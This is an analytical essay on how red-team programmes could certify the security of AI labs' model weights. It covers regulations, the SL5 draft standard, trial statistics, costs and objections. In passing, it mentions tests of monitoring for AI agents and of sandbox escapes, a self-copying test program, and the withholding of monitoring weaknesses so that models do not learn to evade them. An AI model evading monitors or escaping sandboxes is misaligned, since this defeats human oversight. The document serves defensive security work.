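The EU code is voluntary, but companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A signatory must state which attackers its security is meant to stop. The code's list of measures includes red-teaming of networks and physical access. The public may see only a summary, from which the company can remove anything that would weaken its security.

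California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to follow the framework they publish and bars them from making materially false statements about it. A company that promises yearly penetration tests therefore has to carry them out, but the law doesn't require tests from a company that hasn't promised them. Companies must also report certain incidents to the state. Theft of weights counts only if it results in death or injury, so other thefts might never appear in the state's figures. The RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, largely follows SB 53.

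None of these rules sets a success rate that attackers must stay below, or obliges a lab to publish the outcome of an exercise.

### The SL5 draft standard

The SL5 Task Force's March 2026 draft standard is far more detailed about controls. Its listed contributors include the security chief of OpenAI and the deputy security chief of Anthropic, although being listed does not mean they endorse all of it. In it, Thiergart and colleagues propose keeping the weights in "weight enclaves", isolated areas inside a network with no outside connections. Hardware would limit how fast data could leave an enclave, and anyone entering the most secure rooms would need a second authorized person present.

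The draft adds requirements to a catalogue of security controls from NIST, the American standards agency. That catalogue has a family of controls for assessing security, including penetration testing, but the draft uses none of them and mentions penetration testing only where it quotes NIST's text. The first version covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips, and the task force intends to add most controls from existing high-security standards later. The omission therefore does not mean that the task force rejects testing.

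Two of the draft's requirements involve checking whether a defence works. The first, taken from NIST's text, is that organizations test whether data can be taken out. Under NIST's text they choose how often to test, and the draft doesn't set a frequency either. Such a test would especially suit the cap on outgoing data, because the cap is meant to hold even if every other defence has failed. Testers could start with full control inside the enclave and measure how much data they can send out in a day. A single day's result would show a good deal about the cap, though testers would still have to look for routes around it.

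The second requirement is to test a sample of AI chips before accepting a delivery, for instance to confirm that a chip rejects unsigned code. The draft does not specify the sample size. If someone had tampered with 1 percent of a large delivery, the buyer would need to draw 299 chips at random for a 95 percent chance of including at least one altered chip. The tests would also have to reveal the alteration, which a skilled attacker would try to prevent.

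For buildings, the draft lets a lab's own chief security officer or site security manager certify that the site meets the standard. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether self-certification provides "meaningful security assurance" compared with government accreditation.

### An estimate of where labs stand

In a May 2025 talk, Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads the task force, estimated that most frontier labs were "just finishing SL2, getting solidly to SL3" (Thiergart 2025, *Security*). She thought that a few of the most advanced labs might be starting on SL4 and that some labs were much lower.

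This is an informed judgement, not a measurement. Thiergart told her audience that the estimate was her own and that the position was not publicly stated anywhere. She works with the labs' security staff, so she probably knows more than most outsiders. But she also leads a group that exists to promote stronger security, and she argued for urgency in the talk.

It is also unclear what "finishing" a level means, though the word suggests completing RAND's list of measures rather than meeting the level's definition. The estimate is now a year and a half old. Since then, Anthropic has tightened its defences and AI models have made attackers stronger, so the labs could have moved up or down relative to RAND's levels.

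### Six facts about a test

To interpret a test, a reader needs to know at least its objective, the testers' starting access, their effort, how long they had, the outcome and the date. The table compares two disclosures about Anthropic with CISA's account of its attack on a federal agency. A dash means the account cited above does not give that fact.

| | CISA at a federal agency | METR's test of Anthropic's monitoring | Anthropic's search for sandbox escapes |
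|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | Control of the Windows domain | Weaknesses in the monitoring of AI agents | Various evaluation tasks |
| Starting access | None | – | Inside the sandbox |
| Effort | No hours given | One person | – |
| Duration | Five months undiscovered | Three weeks | – |
| Outcome | Domain taken | Several new vulnerabilities | No break-out to outside resources |
| Date | 2023 | February–March 2026 | Reported August 2026 |

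Neither disclosure about Anthropic concerns an attempt by outsiders to steal weights. Anthropic's February appendix would leave all six rows empty for such an attempt. The company may well have commissioned these attacks, since it planned to in 2024, but readers cannot use unpublished results. OpenAI's announcement about SpecterOps likewise confirms that testing takes place but gives no results.

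### Secrecy and confidential review

Labs have good reasons to keep some of this secret. Anthropic's policy lists four grounds for redacting a report: legal duties, intellectual property, privacy, and information that somebody could exploit to cause harm. An account of how a red team reached the weights would plainly fall under the last. In the August report, Anthropic also withheld specific weaknesses in its monitoring to keep them out of search engines and the training data of future models, which might learn from them how to evade the monitoring.

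These reasons apply much more strongly to the route an attack took than to the six facts in the table. An attacker gains little from learning that four people spent ten weeks trying to copy the weights and failed. A success is more sensitive, because attackers would learn that a way in exists, but the lab could wait to publish it until it had fixed the weakness. CISA published its account of the federal agency, including the route, after the agency had made repairs. A lab also has a commercial reason for silence, because admitting that testers reached the weights could alarm customers and investors.

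As a middle course, a lab can show the full record to an outsider who publishes only a judgement. Anthropic has already done this for other risks. For a pilot report on sabotage risk from its models, Anthropic (2025) gave METR all the redacted text and asked whether the redactions were appropriate. METR reports in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that it saw five passages removed from the public version of Anthropic's February 2026 report, along with answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tries to tell readers when a conclusion depends on evidence they cannot see. That review covered the automation of AI research, not the security of the model weights.

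Anthropic's policy now requires an outside review when a report is significantly redacted and covers models past its threshold for automating AI research. Reviewers must have significant experience in evaluating dangerous AI capabilities and no financial interest in the company. They see everything except what the law or Anthropic's legal rights require it to withhold, and they are free to publish their disagreements. Evaluating AI capabilities is a different skill from judging a network's defences, but the policy lets Anthropic divide a report among reviewers by expertise, so it could give the security sections to professional penetration testers.

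An outside reviewer could confirm the six facts about an exercise and say whether the lab's conclusion follows from them, without revealing how the testers got in. But if the lab's confidential report only lists controls, as Anthropic's public appendix does, the reviewer can judge only how those controls are designed. For the reviewer to judge whether they work, the lab would have to include the results of a test attack or let the reviewer commission one.

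## How could a red-team programme certify a security level at an AI lab?

RAND's testing requirements grow with each level. For SL2, an accredited outside firm reviews the system and runs a penetration test. For SL3, the lab hires an elite external team, typically including people from groups such as Google's Project Zero, which hunts for unknown flaws in widely used software. The team gets substantial funding, the system's design and source code, and an employee's login details. It can ask for any further access it needs to test other parts of the defences. It concentrates on the interface through which staff use the weights.

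For SL4, the team also needs a record of dealing with capable foreign intelligence services. Two of the SL4 tests start inside the protected area that holds the weights. In one, people look for creative ways to get information out. In the other, a program keeps trying to copy itself and contact a machine on the internet. SL5 adds a permanent team that searches for unknown flaws relevant to the lab, but doesn't require a larger red team.

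These requirements do not specify how many exercises to run or what results would be good enough. RAND did not intend the levels as a standard, but people already use them to grade labs. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Financial Times report in which two people familiar with the matter put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3.

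### Turning SL3 into a testable claim

SL3 requires that a lab "can likely thwart cybercrime syndicates or insider threats". To test this, a certifier has to specify the attacker, the budget, the duration, the objective, the highest acceptable chance that the attacker succeeds, and the confidence required.

RAND's lowest score for an attack method means a chance of success of up to 20 percent, and the benchmark for a security level generally includes measures against a method only if that level's attackers score higher with it. It therefore seems reasonable to read "likely thwart" as stopping at least four attacks in five. But the scores apply to each method separately. An attacker who tried eight independent methods, each with a 5 percent chance of success, would have a 34 percent chance of succeeding with at least one, so the claim should limit the chance that the whole attack succeeds.

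The table shows how SL3 might look as two testable claims, next to one proposed reading of SL5.

| Term | SL3, outsiders | SL3, insiders | SL5, as one proposal reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Ten experienced professionals | One employee with a research job | About 1,000 specialists working for a state |
| Budget | $1 million | $10,000 | $1 billion |
| Duration | Four months | Four weeks | Two years |
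| Objective | A usable copy of the weights | A usable copy of the weights | A usable copy of the weights |
| Highest chance of success | 20% | 20% | 10–20% |
| Confidence | 95% | 95% | Not stated |
| Clean trials needed at 95% confidence | 14 | 14 | 14–29 |

The programme needs a separate claim about protection against insiders. If a lab pooled seven outsider trials with seven insider trials and every attack failed, the results would limit only the average of the two success rates to 20 percent, and insiders could still succeed more often than that.

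The claim also has to define what counts as a usable copy. A thief could shrink the file by storing each weight at lower precision, and even a quarter of the weights might provide dangerous capabilities. RAND therefore advises assuming that a useful copy is at most a tenth of the file's actual size. A cautious certifier would count an attack as successful once a tenth of the file had left the lab in readable form.

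The SL5 column comes from an online debate. One participant wanted a state's attack to fail 80 to 90 percent of the time over two years, even if it was one of that state's three highest-priority cyber operations of the year. That standard is stricter than RAND's definition of SL5, in which "most" could mean 51 percent and the claim need only be plausible. Another participant doubted that any measures could give a file in regular use even 80 percent protection over two years.

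### A protocol, step by step

A programme to test the SL3 claims could work as follows.

1. An outside certifier writes down the claims, the number of trials and the definition of success before the first trial. It gives a copy to somebody the lab does not control.
2. The lab creates dummy weights, a file of meaningless numbers with the size and format of the real ones. It stores them on the same kind of server, under the same access rules and alarms. Only the trusted agents know that the file is a dummy, so the defenders take any alarm seriously.
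3. The certifier chooses teams from several companies, assigns them to trials at random and forbids them to share what they learn.
4. The certifier keeps the scenarios and starting dates secret.
5. For a trial of a single layer of defence, the team starts from an assumed breach. The trusted agents give it whatever an attacker would have after defeating every other layer.
6. For an insider trial, one tester gets the laptop, account and permissions of a real research job. The certifier draws the job at random, because the lab might otherwise choose one with little access.
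7. The testers log their hours, each stage they attempted and their reason for stopping. The defenders log what they noticed and when. Unfinished attacks then provide censored times for survival analysis, as well as clean results for the count.
8. The programme ends after the planned number of trials or at the first success, whichever comes first. After a success, the lab gets no certificate. It can repair the weakness and apply again, but the certifier publishes the failed attempt alongside any later pass.
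9. The certificate expires after a year, or earlier if the lab makes a material change from a list agreed in advance, such as opening a new data centre or replacing its login system. If the change affects only one layer, the lab repeats only that layer's trials.

If trials by the same team are positively correlated, a given number of trials provides more information when spread across more teams. With a correlation of 0.36 between two trials by the same team, as in the earlier example of automated attackers, 14 trials provide about as much information as 4.4 independent trials if two teams run seven each, and about ten if seven teams run two each.

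The rules also have to cover weaknesses that a team finds but cannot exploit in time. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), an agenda based on interviews and a workshop with experts, recommends that any specification for top-tier red-teaming address this case. One cautious rule would be to tell the next team about the weakness. The agenda also suggests repair deadlines, such as two weeks for urgent vulnerabilities and four for high-priority ones, followed by a retest.

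The dummy protects the real weights from the testers, but a team that reaches it has probably found a way to the real ones too. The trusted agents therefore need the authority to close that route immediately, even if this spoils other trials in progress.

### Testing each layer separately

RAND asks for two independent security layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. The security team should believe that each layer would hold even if all the others had completely failed. Red teams and other reviewers test each layer independently, and if one fails, the whole system counts as having failed.

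A rule that every layer must survive its test becomes harder to pass as a lab adds layers, even though the lab's protection improves. If each layer independently has a 90 percent chance of surviving, a lab with two layers passes 81 percent of the time and a lab with eight passes only 43 percent of the time. The rule is sensible for deciding what to repair, because a layer that fails its test cannot be relied on to back up the others. But it does not measure the chance of theft, since a thief has to get through every layer.

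To estimate that chance, consider a lab with two layers. The outer one covers everything between the internet and a researcher's account. The inner one is an interface that lets researchers run the model without copying its weights. Fourteen clean trials of a layer limit its chance of failing to just under 20 percent, with 95 percent confidence. If the layers fail independently, the chance that a thief defeats both is at most:

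0.2 × 0.2 = 4 percent

Each of the two limits has up to a 5 percent chance of being wrong, so the confidence that both are right is at least 90 percent. The whole programme takes 28 trials. It would take 57 clean trials to show the same 4 percent limit with 90 percent confidence if every attack started from the outside.

Confidence in the limit on the product is higher than 90 percent, because both layers have clean records. If the true product were 4 percent or more, the chance of 28 clean trials would be at most (0.8 × 0.8)¹⁴, or 0.2 percent. A lab that wanted only the limit on the product could stop after six clean trials of each layer, or 12 in total, and still have 90 percent confidence. But the limit on each layer would be 39 percent instead of 20, at 95 percent confidence, so the lab would have to rely on a much weaker limit if the layers turned out not to be independent.

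An insider already has a researcher's account and faces only the inner layer, so the limit for insiders is 20 percent rather than 4 percent. Lowering it to 4 percent at 90 percent confidence would take 57 clean trials of the inner layer. These could be fairly cheap, since each needs one person for four weeks. At an assumed price of $2,000 a day for a skilled tester, all 57 would cost about $2.3 million.

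Good labs will often fail a programme that allows no successful attacks. If each layer fails 5 percent of the time, a thief has a 0.25 percent chance of defeating both, but the lab has only a 24 percent chance of getting through 28 trials with no successful attack. The certifier could instead run 22 trials per layer, 16 more in total, and allow one successful attack on each. Passing would still support an upper bound of 20 percent on each layer's chance of failing, and this lab's chance of passing would rise to 49 percent.

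### One weakness in several layers

Multiplying the two limits is valid only if the layers fail independently. If the same attacks always defeat both layers, the limit for the pair is 20 percent, the same as for one layer.

Layers often share something. Both may rely on the same login service, the same administrators or the same encryption. Suppose that a share c of real attackers hold a secret flaw that opens every layer, and that the testers do not have it. The trials then limit only what the other attackers can do. With k layers, each limited to 20 percent, the chance of theft is at most:

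c + (1 − c) × 0.2ᵏ

| Level | Layers | Clean trials, at 14 per layer | Limit if no attacker has such a flaw | If 1% of attackers have one | If 10% do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL3 | 2 | 28 | 4% | 5% | 14% |
| SL4 | 4 | 56 | 0.16% | 1.2% | 10% |
| SL5 | 8 | 112 | 0.0003% | 1.0% | 10% |

If no attacker has such a flaw, going from two layers to eight reduces the limit from one theft in 25 attacks to one in about 390,000. If one attacker in ten has one, the six extra layers reduce the limit only from 14 to 10 percent of attacks. The joint confidence also falls as layers are added. Adding the errors as before gives a joint confidence of at least 80 percent for four layers and at least 60 percent for eight.

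If several layers of a lab's defences relied on the same encryption method and somebody broke it, they could all fail on the same day, whatever their test records. Constantin (2026) relays an Axios report that AI labs told the US National Security Agency they could plausibly break encryption with more compute.

To reduce this kind of risk, the draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues requires links between buildings to use two encryption devices in a row, from different suppliers. This protects against a fault in one supplier's product, but not against a weakness in a mathematical method that both products use.

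To look for shared weaknesses, a certifier can list everything that two or more layers depend on and run a trial for each item. For example, it could give a team full control of the login service and see which layers fall. If two layers both fall, they were not independent in RAND's sense, and the lab should not multiply their limits. The certifier should also run some trials from the outside, though these will reveal a secret flaw only if one of the teams knows about it. Even if one team in ten did, it would take 22 trials to have a 90 percent chance of seeing the flaw used.

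### What the trials would cost

RAND's descriptions of attackers give a rough idea of the cost. The table uses assumed durations of four months for "several months" and two years for the "years" of an OC5 operation.

| | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and time per trial | 10 for four months | 100 for a year | 1,000 for two years |
| Person-years per trial | 3.3 | 100 | 2,000 |
| Budget per trial | $1 million | $10 million | $1 billion |
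| Person-years for 14 trials | 47 | 1,400 | 28,000 |
| Budget for 14 trials | $14 million | $140 million | $14 billion |

A lab might pay more than these budgets. At $2,000 a day, the testers' time for one OC3 trial would cost about $1.7 million. The 28 layer trials would cost $28 million to $48 million, and 57 trials from the outside would cost $57 million to $97 million. The layer trials would cost less than the reported $78 million for training GPT-4, so a leading lab could afford them.

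Time is a bigger obstacle than money. If four teams work at once, 28 trials of four months each take 28 months, and 57 trials take five years. No lab will leave its network unchanged for that long. Giving each team the full four months for one layer is more cautious than necessary, because a real attacker would have to split that time between two layers. Automated attackers could run some trials of the digital layers much faster, but many runs of one model can't replace trials by different teams.

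A lab could also settle for the original claim, a limit of 20 percent for outsiders. If the layers are independent, three clean trials of each are enough to limit the product to 20 percent with 95 percent confidence. Those six trials would cost $6 million to $10 million and take eight months with three teams working at once. But the result would depend almost entirely on the layers being independent, because three clean trials of a layer limit its own chance of failing only to 63 percent.

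OC4 operations are much harder to sample. If "most" in the definition of SL4 means just over half, five trials without a successful attack would be enough at 95 percent confidence. A rich lab could pay the $50 million budget for these trials, but it could not buy legal cover for wiretaps or the power to intercept communications, which the definition of OC4 also includes. Gekker and colleagues write that commercial teams can imitate OC3 attackers and some OC4 attackers, but that none can fully simulate OC5. They disclose that some of them work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming to AI labs and could profit from their recommendations, but this gives them little reason to understate what commercial teams can do.

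OC5 trials are not feasible. Fourteen two-year trials run one after another would take 28 years. The attackers would also need skills years ahead of public knowledge, and most people with those skills work for states.

A government could provide some of what such a programme needs. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes quarterly "live-fire" exercises led by the NSA, the US military's Cyber Command and the CIA. Their teams would use undisclosed security flaws, break into buildings and log in with insiders' credentials. A presidential order, NSPM-11, is a step in this direction. According to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, it gives the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies 120 days to develop partnerships with willing companies, including partnerships for joint red-team exercises.

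Quarterly exercises would still provide few trials. If all eight exercises in two years failed to breach the lab, the upper limit on an attack's chance of success would be 31 percent, and only for attacks as large as the exercises. A three-month exercise would be much shorter than an OC4 operation. Such exercises would be most valuable for finding routes that commercial testers cannot try.

### Substitutes for trials at SL4 and SL5

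If nobody can stage enough attacks, a certifier has to rely on other evidence.

| Substitute | What it can provide | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Layer tests | A success rate from a position that only a state might reach | A state's operators would do no better from there than the testers |
| Extrapolation | A rough success rate for stronger attackers | Success keeps rising along the fitted curve |
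| Design analysis | A limit that does not depend on the attacker's skill | The equipment works as designed and there is no other route |
| Safety case | A judgement on all the evidence together | The list of possible routes is nearly complete |

Layer tests are the most direct of these. For an OC5 scenario, Gekker and colleagues would give the testers insider credentials, access to the building, full knowledge of the system and the network access that a secret flaw would provide. The testers would not need a state's resources to get that far, but they would still lack a state's skills for the rest of the attack.

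Extrapolating from weaker attackers is the least reliable method. In the earlier example, three curves that fitted the same two results gave success rates for an OC5 attack ranging from 20 to 87 percent. A steep rise in the success rate between OC2 and OC3 trials would be a useful warning, but seeing no rise would not justify certifying SL4.

Calculations from a system's design can sometimes replace trials. For SL4, RAND suggests hardware that limits all continuous output from the protected area to about 5 percent of the weights' size per year. An attacker could then take at most about 50 gigabytes of a one-terabyte model each year through those connections. Taking a tenth of the file, which is the amount that counts as a theft, would need two years, but an OC4 operation lasts one. As long as the hardware works, this result holds however clever the attackers are.

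A certifier can use the same arithmetic to find a bad setting. One of RAND's illustrations for SL3 gives each researcher a monthly output quota of one gigabyte, with a hard limit of 50 accounts. An attacker who controlled all 50 could take 100 gigabytes, a tenth of a one-terabyte model, in two months. With ten accounts, the attacker would need ten months. The certifier should therefore ask how many accounts one attacker could realistically take over, which layer trials can help answer.

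The experts RAND consulted disagreed about limits on output. Some thought them incredibly useful, while others called them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work. Under the draft SL5 standard, data too large for the capped connection leaves the enclave on encrypted disks, so a thief who got such a disk and its key would avoid the cap. Thiergart and colleagues also warn that the cap works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs a lab needs to send out. It will stop working if future models are small or their legitimate output is very large.

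Engineers can combine the different kinds of evidence in a safety case, as they do for systems such as nuclear plants and railways. They state a claim, break it into smaller claims, and give the evidence and remaining doubts for each. For an SL4 lab, the main claim might be that an OC4 operation would fail at least 80 percent of the time. The engineers could list the ways the operation might succeed and put an upper limit on the probability of each, as in this invented example.

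| Way the operation could succeed | Highest chance | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The attackers get around the cap on output | 3% | Design analysis and attempts to send data out |
| They obtain a disk and its key | 4% | Layer trials and physical tests |
| They remove equipment that holds the weights | 3% | Physical tests |
| They use a route that nobody listed | 10% | Expert judgement |
| Total | 20% | |

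The chance that at least one of these happens cannot be more than the sum of their individual chances, even if they are closely related. Adding the chances of different routes is therefore safer than multiplying the chances that different layers fail, which requires the failures to be independent.

The table also shows that trials alone can support little of the case. Showing with 95 percent confidence that attacks on one route succeed at most 3 percent of the time would take 99 clean trials. An automated program that tried to send data out once an hour would make 8,760 attempts in a year, but it would try only the routes its designers thought of. The largest doubt, about routes that nobody listed, rests on judgement. An honest safety case would make that visible, so that critics could argue about the 10 percent instead of about whether the lab "is SL4".

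A safety case suits SL5 particularly well because RAND's definition requires only that somebody could plausibly claim the system would stop most attacks, and whether the claim is plausible depends on the quality of the argument for it. A lab that writes its own safety case could leave out the awkward parts. Paying a second team to find gaps in the case would reduce this risk.

### Objections to certification

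A certificate could give people a false sense of security. Gekker and colleagues warn that red-teaming can do this because organizations often underfund the teams, restrict what they may attack or have no means of enforcing repairs. A lab could pass 28 trials run this way without being secure. The protocol partly addresses this by fixing the budget and permitted methods in advance. The certifier can also specify on the certificate which attacker, duration and limit on success the claim covers, so that nobody can mistake an SL3 result for protection against a state.

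The objection that nobody has shown such tests predict theft is harder to answer. Gekker and colleagues call for studies of whether different assessors reach the same result and whether organizations that score well suffer fewer incidents. For model weights, a study of incidents would have almost no thefts to work with. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists no confirmed, publicly documented thefts of model weights as of December 2025. Researchers can check much sooner whether assessors agree, by having two certifiers examine the same lab.

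Labs might also game the programme. A lab that chose its own testers could pick weak ones, and testers who hoped for another contract might not try very hard. The certifier can prevent the first problem by assigning teams at random, and a large bonus for reaching the dummy weights would give testers a reason to try. The certifier can also give every team a qualifying test on a separate network with planted flaws. Suppose a competent team finds each flaw 80 percent of the time and a careless one 20 percent. With two planted flaws, the competent team has a 4 percent chance of missing both, and the careless team a 64 percent chance. A team could still work hard in the qualifying test and less hard afterwards, so the certifier would also need to read the logs.

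The testers are a security risk. Seven teams of ten would give 70 people detailed knowledge of how the lab protects its weights. If each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing it on to a hostile state, the chance of at least one leak would be about 7 percent. RAND would let at most 50 people at an SL3 lab work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and at most 20 make copies. It also treats important details of the security system as secret at SL4 and above.

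Several precautions would reduce this risk. The lab can vet the testers and require them to work on its machines and leave their notes behind. With layer trials, each team needs full details of only one layer. The lab can also change passwords and keys after each trial. But strict supervision could slow the testers down or stop them from using their best tools, which would make a clean result less convincing. Government teams may already have security clearances, but inviting them in shows a state how to steal the lab's weights. Some foreign customers would probably consider that a weakness.
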